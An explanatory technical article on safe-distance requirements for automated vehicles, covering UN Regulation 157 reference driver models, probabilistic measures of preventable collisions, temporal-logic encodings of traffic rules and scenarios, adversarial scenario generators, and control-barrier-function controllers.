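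The earlier cut-in example shows how a vehicle can run out of time to avoid a collision. The subject vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h when a car 20 m ahead, travelling at 30 km/h, starts to move into its lane at a lateral speed of 1 m/s.

| Time | Event | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The other car starts to move over | 20.0 m |
| 0.38 s | The simulated driver notices it | 16.9 m |
| 0.78 s | The driver recognises the risk | 13.5 m |
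| 1.53 s | The brakes start to act | 7.3 m |
| 2.13 s | Full braking | 2.7 m |
| 2.92 s | The speeds match | 0.3 m |

The cars would touch if the starting gap were less than 19.7 m, which is why the boundary in the earlier test example is about 20 m.

When the leader brakes hard, the 0.4 seconds start once its deceleration passes 5 m/s². The two-second headway in JAMA's deceleration test is enough for this driver to avoid a collision even if the leader brakes at 1 g. From 60 km/h, the cars stop 5 m apart, but from 130 km/h they stop only about half a metre apart.

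A driver whose 0.75-second delay before braking starts only when the TTC drops below 2 seconds can't slow down in time if the closing speed is above about 52 km/h, however far away the slower vehicle was when it first became visible. On a motorway, a car at 135 km/h closes in on a lorry at 80 km/h at 55 km/h. Drivers do this without crashing because they start to slow down much earlier.

### The Fuzzy Safety Model

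The second simulated driver, developed by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, brakes in proportion to the danger. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) makes the case for using it in regulation. The paper argues that safety requirements should define how well an automated vehicle performs without dictating how it operates.

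The name comes from fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model first checks whether the cars' paths will cross. The other car must be ahead, slower and moving towards the subject vehicle, and must be on course to reach the subject vehicle's path before the subject vehicle has fully passed it, with a 0.1-second allowance. The model then calculates two measures.

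The proactive fuzzy surrogate safety metric (PFS) covers sudden braking by the other car. It applies the stopping condition at two braking rates for the subject vehicle, assuming a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and braking by the other car at up to 7 m/s². PFS is 0 if the subject vehicle could stop in time with comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and a margin for the final gap. It is 1 if the vehicle would need to brake at more than 6 m/s². Between the distances for these two rates, PFS changes linearly.

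The critical measure (CFS) covers the case where the other car keeps its speed, as in the cut-in criterion. It is 0 if comfortable braking is enough to match the other car's speed in time, and 1 if even braking at 6 m/s² is not enough.

The two measures determine how hard the driver brakes. If CFS is 0, the driver brakes at PFS × 4 m/s², which never exceeds a comfortable deceleration. If CFS is above 0, the driver brakes at 4 m/s² plus CFS × 2 m/s², up to the maximum of 6 m/s². Braking starts after the reaction time and builds up with the same jerk as in the Japanese model.

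For a subject vehicle at a steady 60 km/h and another car in its path at 30 km/h, the two drivers choose these decelerations at different gaps:

| Gap | Fuzzy Safety Model | Careful and competent driver |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | none | none |
| 40 m | 1.8 m/s² | none |
| 30 m | 4.0 m/s² | none |
| 20 m | 4.0 m/s² | none |
| 14 m | 4.6 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |
| 10 m | 6.0 m/s² | 7.6 m/s² |

The fuzzy driver starts to slow down at a gap of 46 m, and the Japanese driver at 16.7 m. The fuzzy driver also reacts sooner to a cut-in, because it has no wandering zone and doesn't take a separate 0.4 seconds to judge the risk. In the example, the other car's sideways speed immediately jumps to 1 m/s, so the fuzzy driver's brakes start to act after 0.75 seconds instead of 1.53.

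That makes a large difference to which crashes count as preventable. The fuzzy driver avoids the example crash from any starting gap above about 14 m, although its brakes are weaker, while the Japanese driver needs 19.7 m. The binding cut-in criterion falls between them, at a starting gap of about 18 m. At 1 m/s sideways, the other car takes 1.1 seconds to reach the measuring point, and the gap must then be 8.7 m. An ADS that crashed from a starting gap of 19 m would break the regulation even though the Japanese driver would have crashed too. A crash from 16 m would be unpreventable for the Japanese driver but preventable for the fuzzy driver, and the regulation allows guidance from either.

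Under the regulation, an automated system is expected to prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by the human standard. In most cut-ins, a car that continuously monitors all directions should start responding sooner than the 1.5 seconds assumed in the Japanese driver model.

### Do real drivers behave like this?

In *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023) define "careful" as noticing a risk in time and "competent" as handling the car well in an emergency. The Japanese model's numbers come from emergency braking by trained drivers, so they are a reasonable measure of competence. Wang and colleagues class it as a "last second" model, whose trigger is usually set very late to avoid braking for false alarms, and conclude that such models are generally not careful enough. They prefer models that anticipate risk, such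 as the fuzzy model.

Other research in the survey supports the criticism. Drivers in one study of city driving began to brake at a TTC of three to four seconds, and participants in a driving test began at 2.5 seconds, both above the Japanese model's two seconds.

Neither model steers, but people do when braking alone won't prevent a crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has built a reference driver that can brake and steer. It is never impaired, always watches the conflict, and times its response by how surprising the other vehicle's behaviour is. Wang and colleagues treat it as a pioneering model, although Waymo has not fully described how the model generates its steering path.

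Researchers have also compared both UN models with the responses of real drivers in safety-critical situations, and found that neither performs like the competent and careful driver it is meant to represent. If a model performs worse than a careful driver, systems can pass despite crashes that people would avoid, and if it performs too well, systems can fail because of crashes that nobody could have prevented.

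Even a perfect reference driver would give the wrong result about which collisions are avoidable if the scenario were unrealistic. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested this with 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a lead vehicle braking at more than 2 m/s², all taken from drone recordings of German motorways. They ran reference drivers through each recorded event at ten starting headways, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds, then repeated the runs with each event reduced to a few parameters, as in the UN procedure.

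Simplifying the events often changed the result. For braking leaders, the UN's simplified version missed many crashes that occurred when the leader braked as recorded. For cut-ins, the results agreed better when the other car could speed up or slow down instead of holding its speed. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require testers to justify their simplifications. Extra parameters make a scenario more faithful, but they make it harder to cover all combinations and to estimate how often each occurs.

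### Putting a probability on "preventable"

Both UN models give a yes-or-no answer for each scenario. Real drivers vary, and *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) gives a probability instead. It uses 63 hours of data from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route of city streets, country roads and motorways six times in the same instrumented car.

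They first define "reasonably foreseeable" by how rarely a driver meets something worse. In the recordings, the vehicle ahead braked 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. If one braking event per ten hours may fall outside the foreseeable range, the range has to contain 99.5 percent of these events. They fitted a smooth probability curve to the recordings, which puts the upper end of the range at a deceleration of 3.0 m/s². If only one event per 100 hours may fall outside, the upper end is 5.4 m/s².

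A second statistical method, which uses only the most extreme tenth of the recordings, puts those two limits at 2.3 and 3.4 m/s². A leader braking at 4.5 m/s² is therefore foreseeable by the first method but not by the second, although the data and threshold are the same. The study suggests that a threshold of one event per 100 hours needs at least roughly 100 hours of data, so 63 hours are too few. A fleet of automated cars would need a much stricter threshold, and therefore much more data.

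The standard for "preventable" is a simulated driver who is skilled and attentive, aims for a headway of 1.2 seconds and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². The driver's reaction time varies at random around an average of 0.92 seconds. In 10,000 random simulations of each type of event, this driver crashed nine times when the vehicle ahead braked, 24 times when a vehicle cut in and never behind a slower vehicle. Because crashes were rare, further simulations concentrated on the most dangerous cases, and the results were corrected for this selection.

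| Event | Events per hour of driving | Probability that the simulated driver crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 20.6 | 0.0008 |
| Cut-in | 4.7 | 0.002 |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 4.6 | 0.000003 |

The last figure is very uncertain, as its estimated error is almost as large as the figure itself.

Multiplying the columns shows that the simulated driver would crash about once every 62 hours behind a braking leader and once every 103 hours in a cut-in, or once every 39 hours from the two causes together. Real drivers, even unskilled ones, go far longer between crashes, so an ADS that only matched these probabilities would be dangerous. The simulated rate is presumably so high partly because of the crude driver model, which can't steer and doesn't look past the car ahead. The fitted curve also gives some probability to events more extreme than any in the recordings. De Gelder and Op den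 Camp present the case study as a proof of concept and warn that the result depends strongly on the chosen driver model.

They propose two ways to use such numbers, which resemble the two kinds of test objective in ISO 34502. A regulator could compare the ADS with the driver over a whole type of event, such as all cut-ins, or judge each scenario separately and treat a collision as preventable if the driver avoids it more than half the time. Under the second approach, if a leader brakes at 5 m/s² and loses 85 percent of its speed, the crash is preventable when the cars start at 10 or 20 m/s, but not at 30 m/s or more.

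The second approach is closer to the UN regulation, but its 50 percent threshold is also a choice. Under that threshold, an ADS would not have to avoid a crash that 45 out of 100 skilled drivers would have avoided. A stricter threshold would require the system to prevent more collisions, but de Gelder and Op den Camp note that demanding success in every such scenario could delay cars that would already make the roads safer overall.

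### From fixed formulas to a safety case

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which cover automated driving much more broadly than lane keeping. Under both, the manufacturer shows that its system is safe with a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The required level of safety is again that of a competent and careful human driver.

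Regulation 157 contains an early form of this approach. The manufacturer has to document its safety concept, and the approval authority verifies the argument through spot checks and tests. The regulation calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This definition does not include a reaction time or braking rate, so the regulation's formulas and two simulated drivers supply these values.

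A UN regulation doesn't become binding as soon as WP.29 adopts it. The countries in the underlying agreement have six months to object after they receive the text. Regulation 157 went out as a draft on 22 July 2020 and took effect exactly six months later. Regulation 185 went out in mid-2026, so countries could still object after the vote. By contrast, each country has to turn a global technical regulation into national law.

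The new general regulation on automated driving may also replace the old formulas for some cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes a proposal for the June session. Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems already approved under the general regulation. The distance table and the cut-in criterion would then not bind those systems directly, although manufacturers could still use them as evidence.

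European Union rules mix the two approaches. According to Wang and colleagues, Regulation 2022/1426, on automated driving systems, sets its validation target in accidents per hour instead of per kilometre so that speed doesn't affect the figure. Elli and Weast had criticised the 2021 draft for leaving phrases such as "sufficient space" undefined, which would let each developer interpret them differently. They proposed the RSS formulas as definitions.

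The same difficulty applies to a safety case. If the manufacturer chooses the reference driver, it also decides whether a cut-in at 16 m counts as preventable, and the assessor must judge whether that choice is fair.

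## How are safe distances written as formulas that a computer can check?

A safe-distance inequality applies to a single instant, but traffic rules also depend on order and timing. For example, the UN lane-keeping regulation allows the gap to become too short when another car cuts in, as long as the system restores it afterwards. To check recordings against such a rule, a program needs a precise statement of when the gap may be short and for how long. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time, can express these conditions.

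### Always, eventually, until

An STL formula combines inequalities, such as d ≥ 2v_r for a two-second headway, using "and", "or", "not" and three operators:

- **G, "always".** G φ is true if φ holds at every moment from now on.
- **F, "eventually".** F φ is true if φ holds at some moment from now on.
- **U, "until".** φ U ψ is true if ψ holds at some moment and φ holds at every moment before that.

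A subscript limits an operator to a time window, in seconds from now. For example, G[2,3] (v > 5) is true if the speed v stays above 5 between two and three seconds from now.

Linear temporal logic, an older relative, can express the order of events but not how many seconds pass between them. Metric temporal logic adds the seconds, but usually gives only a true-or-false answer. STL can also give a number, called robustness, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. Its size is the margin. A program calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

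1. For an inequality p ≥ 0, the robustness is p. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, use a more general definition, the distance from the measured state to the nearest state where the answer changes.
2. "Not" reverses the sign.
3. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
4. "Always" takes the smallest value in the window, and "eventually" takes the largest.
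5. For "until", the program considers each moment at which ψ might hold. It takes the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before, and keeps the best result.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 54 m apart. The leader brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds. The follower holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². With the RSS values used earlier, the recording looks like this:

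| Time | Follower | Leader | Gap d | d − 2v_r | RSS distance d_min | d − d_min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 54 m | 4 m | 42.2 m | 11.8 m |
| 1 s | 25 m/s | 21 m/s | 52 m | 2 m | 53.7 m | −1.7 m |
| 2 s | 19 m/s | 17 m/s | 49 m | 11 m | 34.6 m | 14.4 m |
| 3 s | 13 m/s | 17 m/s | 50 m | 24 m | 12.0 m | 38.0 m |

The headway rule is G (d ≥ 2v_r). Its robustness is the lowest value in the fifth column, 2 m, so the follower obeys it. The RSS formula, G (d ≥ d_min), has a robustness of −1.7 m, so the follower violates it. The results differ because only RSS takes the leader's lower speed into account.

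A rule that gives the follower one second to recover is

G (d < d_min → F[0,1] (d ≥ d_min))

"If A then B" means "not A, or B", so at each moment the program takes the larger of the current margin and the largest margin in the next second. At 1 s this value is 14.4 m, because the gap is safe again at 2 s. The lowest value over the recording is 11.8 m, which is positive, so the follower obeys this rule.

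### Rules that a car must obey

RSS sets no fixed recovery time and requires only the proper response. Hekmatnejad and colleagues encode this response as a formula triggered at the danger threshold. While the danger lasts, the vehicle must limit its acceleration during the response time and brake after it.

The "until" operator doesn't fit this rule, because it would require the gap to become safe before the recording ends. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a related operator, "release", under which the duty to brake lasts until the gap is safe or, if it never is, until the recording ends. They also adjust it so that the duty never starts if the gap becomes safe again during the response time. In the recording above, the gap is too short at 1 s and safe at 2 s, the first sample after the 0.6-second response time. The follower therefore never has to brake, and it obeys RSS.

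Human drivers in CommonRoad, a public library of traffic scenarios, committed few violations when checked against the formulas. This result assumes fast reactions, which shorten the RSS distance.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for German traffic law. They first collected the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, then wrote each rule out in precise everyday language that lawyers could check. Only then did they define the measurable terms and write the formula. Their rule for following distance, in metric temporal logic, is

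G (same lane ∧ other vehicle in front ∧ ¬O[0,3] (cut-in begins) → d > d_safe)

The operator O, "once", refers to the past. The rule doesn't apply if the other vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds, so a driver has three seconds to restore the gap, the same time that the appeal court in Hamm allows.

Only 62.9 percent of more than 2,500 vehicles obeyed the rule, which is surprisingly few because the required distance is very short. The rule uses the stopping condition with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader, which gives about 10 m when both cars are doing 100 km/h. The result is probably low partly because the condition must always hold, so a vehicle fails if it breaks it for a single instant. The definition of sharing a lane probably contributes too. Two vehicles share a lane if any part of each is in it, so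 a driver who pulls out late to overtake a lorry also breaks the rule.

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) turns the same sentence of German law into a three-second headway rule, because its recordings come from the United States, where a three-second headway is recommended. At 100 km/h this rule requires 83 m, eight times the distance required by the other formula. Both formulas are exact, but the law contains no numbers that could be used to choose between them.

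The words "as a rule" in the statute are also hard to write as a formula, because they allow exceptions that nobody has listed in full. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses two formulas. One is true only if the driver has certainly kept the rule, and the other only if the driver has certainly broken it. The second requires, for instance, that the vehicles are not in a convoy and are travelling faster than 10 m/s. When neither formula is true, a person has to decide.

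Researchers have since reused and extended these rules. Lin and colleagues give the German distance rule to their language-model planner as one of the formulas its actions must satisfy. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions with traffic lights, signs or neither. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites a 2024 system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

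### Scenarios that a program must find

A formula can also describe an event, such as a dangerous cut-in, so that a program can find it in a recording or create it in a simulator. Rules mostly use "always", while scenarios mostly use "eventually" and "until", because they describe something that happens. Reimann and colleagues wrote all 24 traffic scenarios of ISO 34502 in this way, using the RSS distance to define danger. Each scenario has the same template:

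scenario = initially safe ∧ road section ∧ disturbance

- **Initially safe** means that the two vehicles don't violate RSS for the first 0.6 seconds. Early versions lacked this condition, and most formulas were then true of any recording that began with two cars already too close.
- **Road section** is the main roadway, a merge zone or a departure zone.
- **Disturbance** combines any starting conditions, such as who is in front, with the behaviour of the subject vehicle and of the other vehicle up to the moment of danger.

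Danger has the same definition in every scenario:

danger = G[0,m] (RSS violation)

An RSS violation is a dangerous situation as RSS defines it, and m is how long it must last. If m is zero, a single instant is enough. The formula uses the RSS distances but does not cover the proper response or who is responsible.

For a cut-in, the other vehicle's behaviour is

cut-in = ¬same lane ∧ F (danger ∧ F[0,m] (same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead))

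In words, the vehicles start in different lanes. At some later moment there is danger, and at that moment or within m seconds of it, both vehicles are in the subject vehicle's lane, with the other vehicle in front. Scenario 1 also requires the subject vehicle to keep its lane until the danger arises.

The earlier cut-in example shows how a program would evaluate this. The subject vehicle is doing 60 km/h, and a car 20 m ahead in the next lane is doing 30 km/h.

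1. The gap is shorter than the 38.8 m that RSS requires. But with the sideways limits that Reimann and colleagues chose (1.5 m/s² for both acceleration and braking), two cars driving straight need 1.08 m between them and these have 1.6 m. The scenario is initially safe.
2. The other car starts to move over at 1 m/s. The required sideways distance jumps to 2.6 m, so there is danger at once.
3. After 0.8 seconds the car crosses the lane marking, still about 13 m ahead. The danger continues and both cars are now in the same lane, so the formula is true.

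The cut-in formula does not require the lane change to be recent. If a car moves into the subject vehicle's lane far ahead and the subject vehicle slowly catches up until the gap is too short, the formula still classifies this as a cut-in.

### What the motorway recordings show

Reimann and colleagues tested the formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They calibrated the RSS distance to match the "half the speedometer" rule. They found 99,656 pairs of cars that came too close, but two thirds of the recordings did not show the pair at a safe distance for 0.6 seconds beforehand, often because the drone filmed only a short stretch of road. That left 32,398 recordings, or traces, in which danger arises. Checking them took about two hours on a laptop.

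| Reading of the standard | Traces matched | Share | Cut-ins found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 24,038 | 74.2% | 4,091 |
| "Deceleration" includes braking, "acceleration" includes speeding up | 30,288 | 93.5% | 4,091 |
| Vehicles may also be partly alongside, and cut-ins may be from behind | 31,139 | 96.1% | 9,364 |

Most of the improvement comes from the change in the second row. Requiring the danger to last for 0.6 seconds instead of an instant barely alters the shares, which become 74.7 and 96.8 percent. The literal formulas match 21,941 traces each for "acceleration" and "deceleration". These equal counts suggest that the data contain each pair of cars twice, once with each car as the subject vehicle, so the number of separate encounters would be about half the number of traces.

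The reported precision, the share of matches that are real disturbances, is 100 percent by definition. A trace counts as a real disturbance if the cars are safe at first and then in danger, and every scenario formula contains both conditions.

The 96.1 percent is the recall, the share of real disturbances that at least one formula matches. It could have been low, so it is evidence that the ISO scenarios, interpreted loosely, describe nearly all cases in which two cars on a main roadway come closer than the RSS distance. It doesn't measure how many of those cases a driver would call dangerous. Many may be ordinary close following, which UDV found to be common on German motorways. The count also leaves out hazards that RSS overlooks.

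The choice of danger measure matters even more when counting cut-ins. Reimann and colleagues compare their result with two counts that Schneider and others published in 2020 from the same recordings.

| Measure of danger | Cut-ins |
|---|---|
| RSS distance, extended formula | 9,364 |
| Time headway under 2 seconds | 7,219 |
| Time to collision under 4 seconds | 144 |

Headway and RSS give similar numbers because both measure whether the follower could avoid a collision if the leader braked. Time to collision is short only if the cars are already closing fast. It is usually long when a driver cuts into a short gap, because most such drivers are travelling at about the same speed as the car behind.

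The first two figures are close partly by coincidence, though. Schneider and others counted only vehicles that moved in front of the subject vehicle, whereas the extended formula also counts those that moved in behind it. The literal formula, which requires the other vehicle to be in front, gives 4,091. A third analysis, by Zlocki and others, found only 1,017 cut-ins even without a danger measure, because it set a maximum distance and required the other car to keep moving sideways throughout. A tester who reports how many dangerous cut-ins a road produces therefore has to publish the definitions of both the cut-in and the danger.

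### When the margin misleads

Robustness lets an optimiser search for dangerous situations automatically. The optimiser runs a simulation, calculates the robustness of a safety formula, changes the traffic slightly, and keeps the changes that lower the robustness. When the robustness falls below zero, the optimiser has found a violation. Researchers call this search falsification.

The method works only if a worse situation always gets a worse score, and the RSS danger formula as first written does not ensure this. The formula requires the distance x between the two cars' fronts to be at least zero and at most some limit. The robustness of two conditions joined by "and" is the smaller of their margins. With a limit of 50 m, the danger score is therefore 5 both at x = 45 m and at x = 5 m, where the cars are almost touching. It peaks at 25 when x = 25 m, so an optimiser looking for danger would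 avoid the closest encounters. Reimann and colleagues fix this by comparing 1/x with 1/limit, which leaves the true-or-false answer unchanged and makes the score rise steadily as the cars get closer.

They had found an earlier mistake by using STL Debugger, a tool that draws example recordings that satisfy a formula. Their first definition of danger was so loose that one example showed two cars too far apart to affect each other.

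### Searching for failures that are the car's own fault

A search rewarded for any collision tends to find crashes nobody could have avoided. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) simulated a pedestrian crossing in which the search controlled the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. In a typical result, the car slowed down and the pedestrian walked into its side. The researchers then changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had already broken the RSS proper response. In most of the new failures, the car was at fault for more than a quarter of the simulation. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

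In *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020), Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos measured how many tests such a filter removes. They simulated a car on a three-lane motorway with two others moving at random, and checked 1,000 runs against two formulas, one requiring fixed minimum distances from the other cars and one expressing the RSS proper response.

- In 210 runs the car broke both.
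- In 384 it broke only the distance formula. The cars came too close, but the car under test had responded properly, so the researchers discarded these runs as uninformative.
- In 19 it broke only RSS. It drove improperly and got away with it.

The RSS limits were for demonstration only, so the numbers illustrate the method and shouldn't be read as rates. These limits assume that the leader never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² and that the follower brakes at 4 m/s² or more, although RSS requires the follower's minimum braking to be lower than the leader's maximum. With these values, the required gap between two cars travelling at 20 m/s is zero. In some of the 384 discarded runs, a car may therefore have been following too closely.

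The optimiser found RSS violations in 594 of 1,000 runs when it searched for near-collisions, but in only 58 of 350 (17 percent) when it searched for violations directly. Random sampling found them in 23 percent of runs. One possible reason is that the RSS formula compares distances in metres with accelerations in m/s², so the lowest value doesn't reliably correspond to the worst driving.

### Two generators from 2026

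More recent systems train a neural network to drive the other vehicle, and use distance models to decide which crashes to keep. ScenePilot, the generator by Ruan and colleagues, searches for crashes that the car under test could physically avoid but doesn't. It gives each moment two scores. The first comes from a small network, trained during the search, that estimates how close the car is to crashing. The second starts from the no-delay braking distance, allows for how far the car could swerve before impact, and is negative when no braking or steering could prevent the crash.

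The training rewards risk as long as the physical score stays above a threshold. If the score falls below the threshold or is about to, the training switches to raising the score. Ruan and colleagues decide whether to switch at each step because an average over a whole run could look acceptable even if a few moments were physically impossible.

On eight standard types of traffic situation in the CARLA simulator, ScenePilot caused a collision in 89.3 percent of runs, compared with 83.1 percent for ChatScene, the strongest of seven other generators. These figures are weak evidence of how well driving systems cope with difficult traffic, because the three controllers under test received only four inputs, and the only input about other traffic was whether a vehicle was in front. Ruan and colleagues also tested stronger systems on 100 unprotected left turns. ScenePilot made CARLA's built-in autopilot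 crash in 11 percent of them and TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, in 16 percent. KING, an older generator, made the autopilot crash in 9 percent and TransFuser in 4 percent.

The scenarios are also useful for training. One controller initially crashed in 85.4 percent of test cases. On routes it had not seen, it crashed in 7.2 percent after training on ScenePilot's scenarios and 13.4 percent after training on ChatScene's. Training on ScenePilot's scenarios led to far fewer crashes than training on ChatScene's in lane changes (12.5 percent against 55 percent), but more with obstacles on a straight road (20 percent against 5 percent).

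*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference drivers in UN Regulation 157 as the standard for judging crashes. Its scenario generator, CARS, picks the surrounding vehicle most likely to cause a conflict and reconsiders the choice at every step. A network then steers that vehicle towards the car under test and is rewarded for both sustained approaches and collisions. After a crash, the researchers replay the encounter with a reference driver in place of the car and the other vehicle's path unchanged. The crash counts against the car only if the reference driver avoids it, so a crash that a perfect machine could avoid may not count.

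They applied the same check to three other generators, STRIVE, SafeSim and Bezier-CAT, on city traffic from the nuScenes data set. The table shows the share of each generator's crashes that each reference would have avoided. The last column shows the average share of time that the other vehicle exceeded plausible limits on acceleration or jerk.

| Generator | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese driver | RSS | Implausible motion |
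|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |

A developer would learn nothing about the car from most of the older generators' crashes. Of the crashes from CARS, all three references would have avoided 73.8 percent, and none would have avoided 2.2 percent. Whether the remaining 24 percent were avoidable depends on the choice of reference, as it did with the fuzzy and Japanese drivers for cut-ins at around 16 m.

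CARS also worked without further training on Chinese motorways and German roundabouts. The fuzzy driver would have avoided 76.4 percent of the crashes on the motorways and 57.5 percent on the roundabouts. The reference drivers only brake along the car's original path, so they have fewer ways to avoid a crash when vehicles approach from the side. Xiao and colleagues therefore claim attribution only for conflicts along the road. CARS uses one attacking vehicle at a time and includes no pedestrians or cyclists.

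A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of safety than passing a grid of test points like JAMA's, where a regulator can at least see which cases the car has passed. No general algorithm can decide whether a driving system satisfies an STL formula in every situation, as Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos point out, so a search can only look for counterexamples. If it finds none, the car may be safe or the search may have missed them.

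## How does a controller keep the car at a safe distance?

A program that checks a recording can report that a gap was too short, but a controller has to choose its next command before that happens. Engineers build the distance into the driving software in three main ways:

- The planner calculates a trajectory by optimisation, with the distance as a constraint on the solution.
- The planner chooses freely, and a safety filter changes any command that would break the constraint.
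- A checker verifies each plan before the car carries it out and keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready in case no plan passes.

### A constraint inside the planner

In model predictive control, the controller calculates the best sequence of accelerations and steering angles for the next few seconds, carries out the first step, and then recalculates. The designer decides what "best" means, such as using little energy or staying close to a target speed. The whole sequence must satisfy constraints on speed, comfort and distance.

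Hadjigeorgiou and Timotheou (2025), in *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization*, use this method to plan energy-saving approaches to a junction. Their distance constraint is

d ≥ max(δ, (v_r − v_f)·t_g)

where δ is a fixed minimum gap and t_g is a chosen time. The second part is a minimum time to collision, so it requires no gap at all when the cars travel at the same speed. With δ at 5 m, two cars doing 50 km/h could drive 5 m apart. If the leader braked hard, a follower with equally good brakes and a half-second delay would need 6.9 m and would hit it. The constraint works in their setting because they assume that the optimiser knows the leader's whole trajectory in advance. On an open road, a controller has only a forecast.

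*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses RSS and the available tyre grip to limit the accelerations and steering angles that the optimiser may choose at every step of its plan. Braking and cornering share this grip. For example, if a slippery road allows 2.9 m/s² in total and a bend already uses 1.9 m/s², 2.2 m/s² remains for braking, because the two accelerations act at right angles and don't simply add. From 50 km/h the car then needs 44 m to stop, compared with 16 m at 6 m/s². The controller runs 20 times a second, and every two seconds a separate model uses the camera image to update the limits for road surface and visibility. In simulations with varied weather and lighting, the system completed every trial and did better than a conventional predictive controller.

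### Why the constraint must stay satisfiable

A car can satisfy a distance constraint now and be unable to satisfy it a moment later. Suppose the rule is to stay at least 30 m behind the car ahead. A car travelling at 28 m/s, 31 m behind one travelling at 20 m/s, obeys the rule. But even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to 27 m before the speeds match.

An optimiser in that position has no solution to return. A common workaround is to replace the constraint with a penalty for breaking it. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that such soft constraints can still permit violations, especially early in training or in traffic unlike the training data. A guarantee therefore requires that, from every state that satisfies the constraint, the car has at least one command that keeps it satisfied. Control engineers call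 a set of states with this property invariant. The stopping condition has this property as long as the leader brakes no harder than assumed, and Strauss and Mitsch used it as the invariant in their proof of RSS.

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead needs to end its plan in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Otherwise it could obey every constraint for three seconds and finish at 30 m/s just behind a stationary queue. Lin and colleagues call such a state invariably safe, and give the example of one from which the car can stay safe by switching on an adaptive cruise control that has been proved correct.

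### The headway barrier function

A control barrier function turns a safety condition into a limit on the next command. It is a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a headway of 1.8 seconds, the derivation has four steps:

1. Set h = d − 1.8·v_r, which is positive when the headway is longer than 1.8 seconds.
2. The gap d changes at the rate v_f − v_r, and the follower's speed changes at its acceleration a. Therefore dh/dt = v_f − v_r − 1.8·a.
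3. Require dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ (gamma) is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as h does, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all.
4. Rearrange to get the limit on the acceleration: a ≤ (v_f − v_r + γh)/1.8.

If the car always obeys this limit, h shrinks no faster than an exponential decay and never becomes negative. The constant γ determines how early the limit starts to restrict the car. In the table, the follower travels at 28 m/s and the leader at 24 m/s.

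| Gap | h | Limit with γ = 0.2 per second | Limit with γ = 0.5 per second | Limit with γ = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 19.6 m | 0.0 m/s² | +3.2 m/s² | +8.7 m/s² |
| 60 m | 9.6 m | −1.2 m/s² | +0.44 m/s² | +3.1 m/s² |
| 52 m | 1.6 m | −2.0 m/s² | −1.8 m/s² | −1.3 m/s² |
| 50.4 m | 0 m | −2.2 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² |

With γ = 0.5, the follower may still speed up slightly at 60 m but has to brake at 52 m.

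A safety filter applies this limit by replacing the planner's command with the nearest one that obeys it. If the planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² with a 60 m gap, the filter reduces it to 0.44 m/s². A command to slow down would pass unchanged. When there are several other vehicles and the car can also steer, each vehicle adds a limit, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, to find the smallest change to the command that satisfies all the limits.

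### When the barrier needs impossible braking

The derivation assumes that the car can always brake as hard as the limit requires. Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s pulls in 50.4 m ahead of one travelling at 28 m/s. The headway is exactly 1.8 seconds, so h = 0 and the state counts as safe. But the limit is (8 − 28)/1.8 = −11.1 m/s², and most cars can't brake that hard. If the follower can't, h becomes negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

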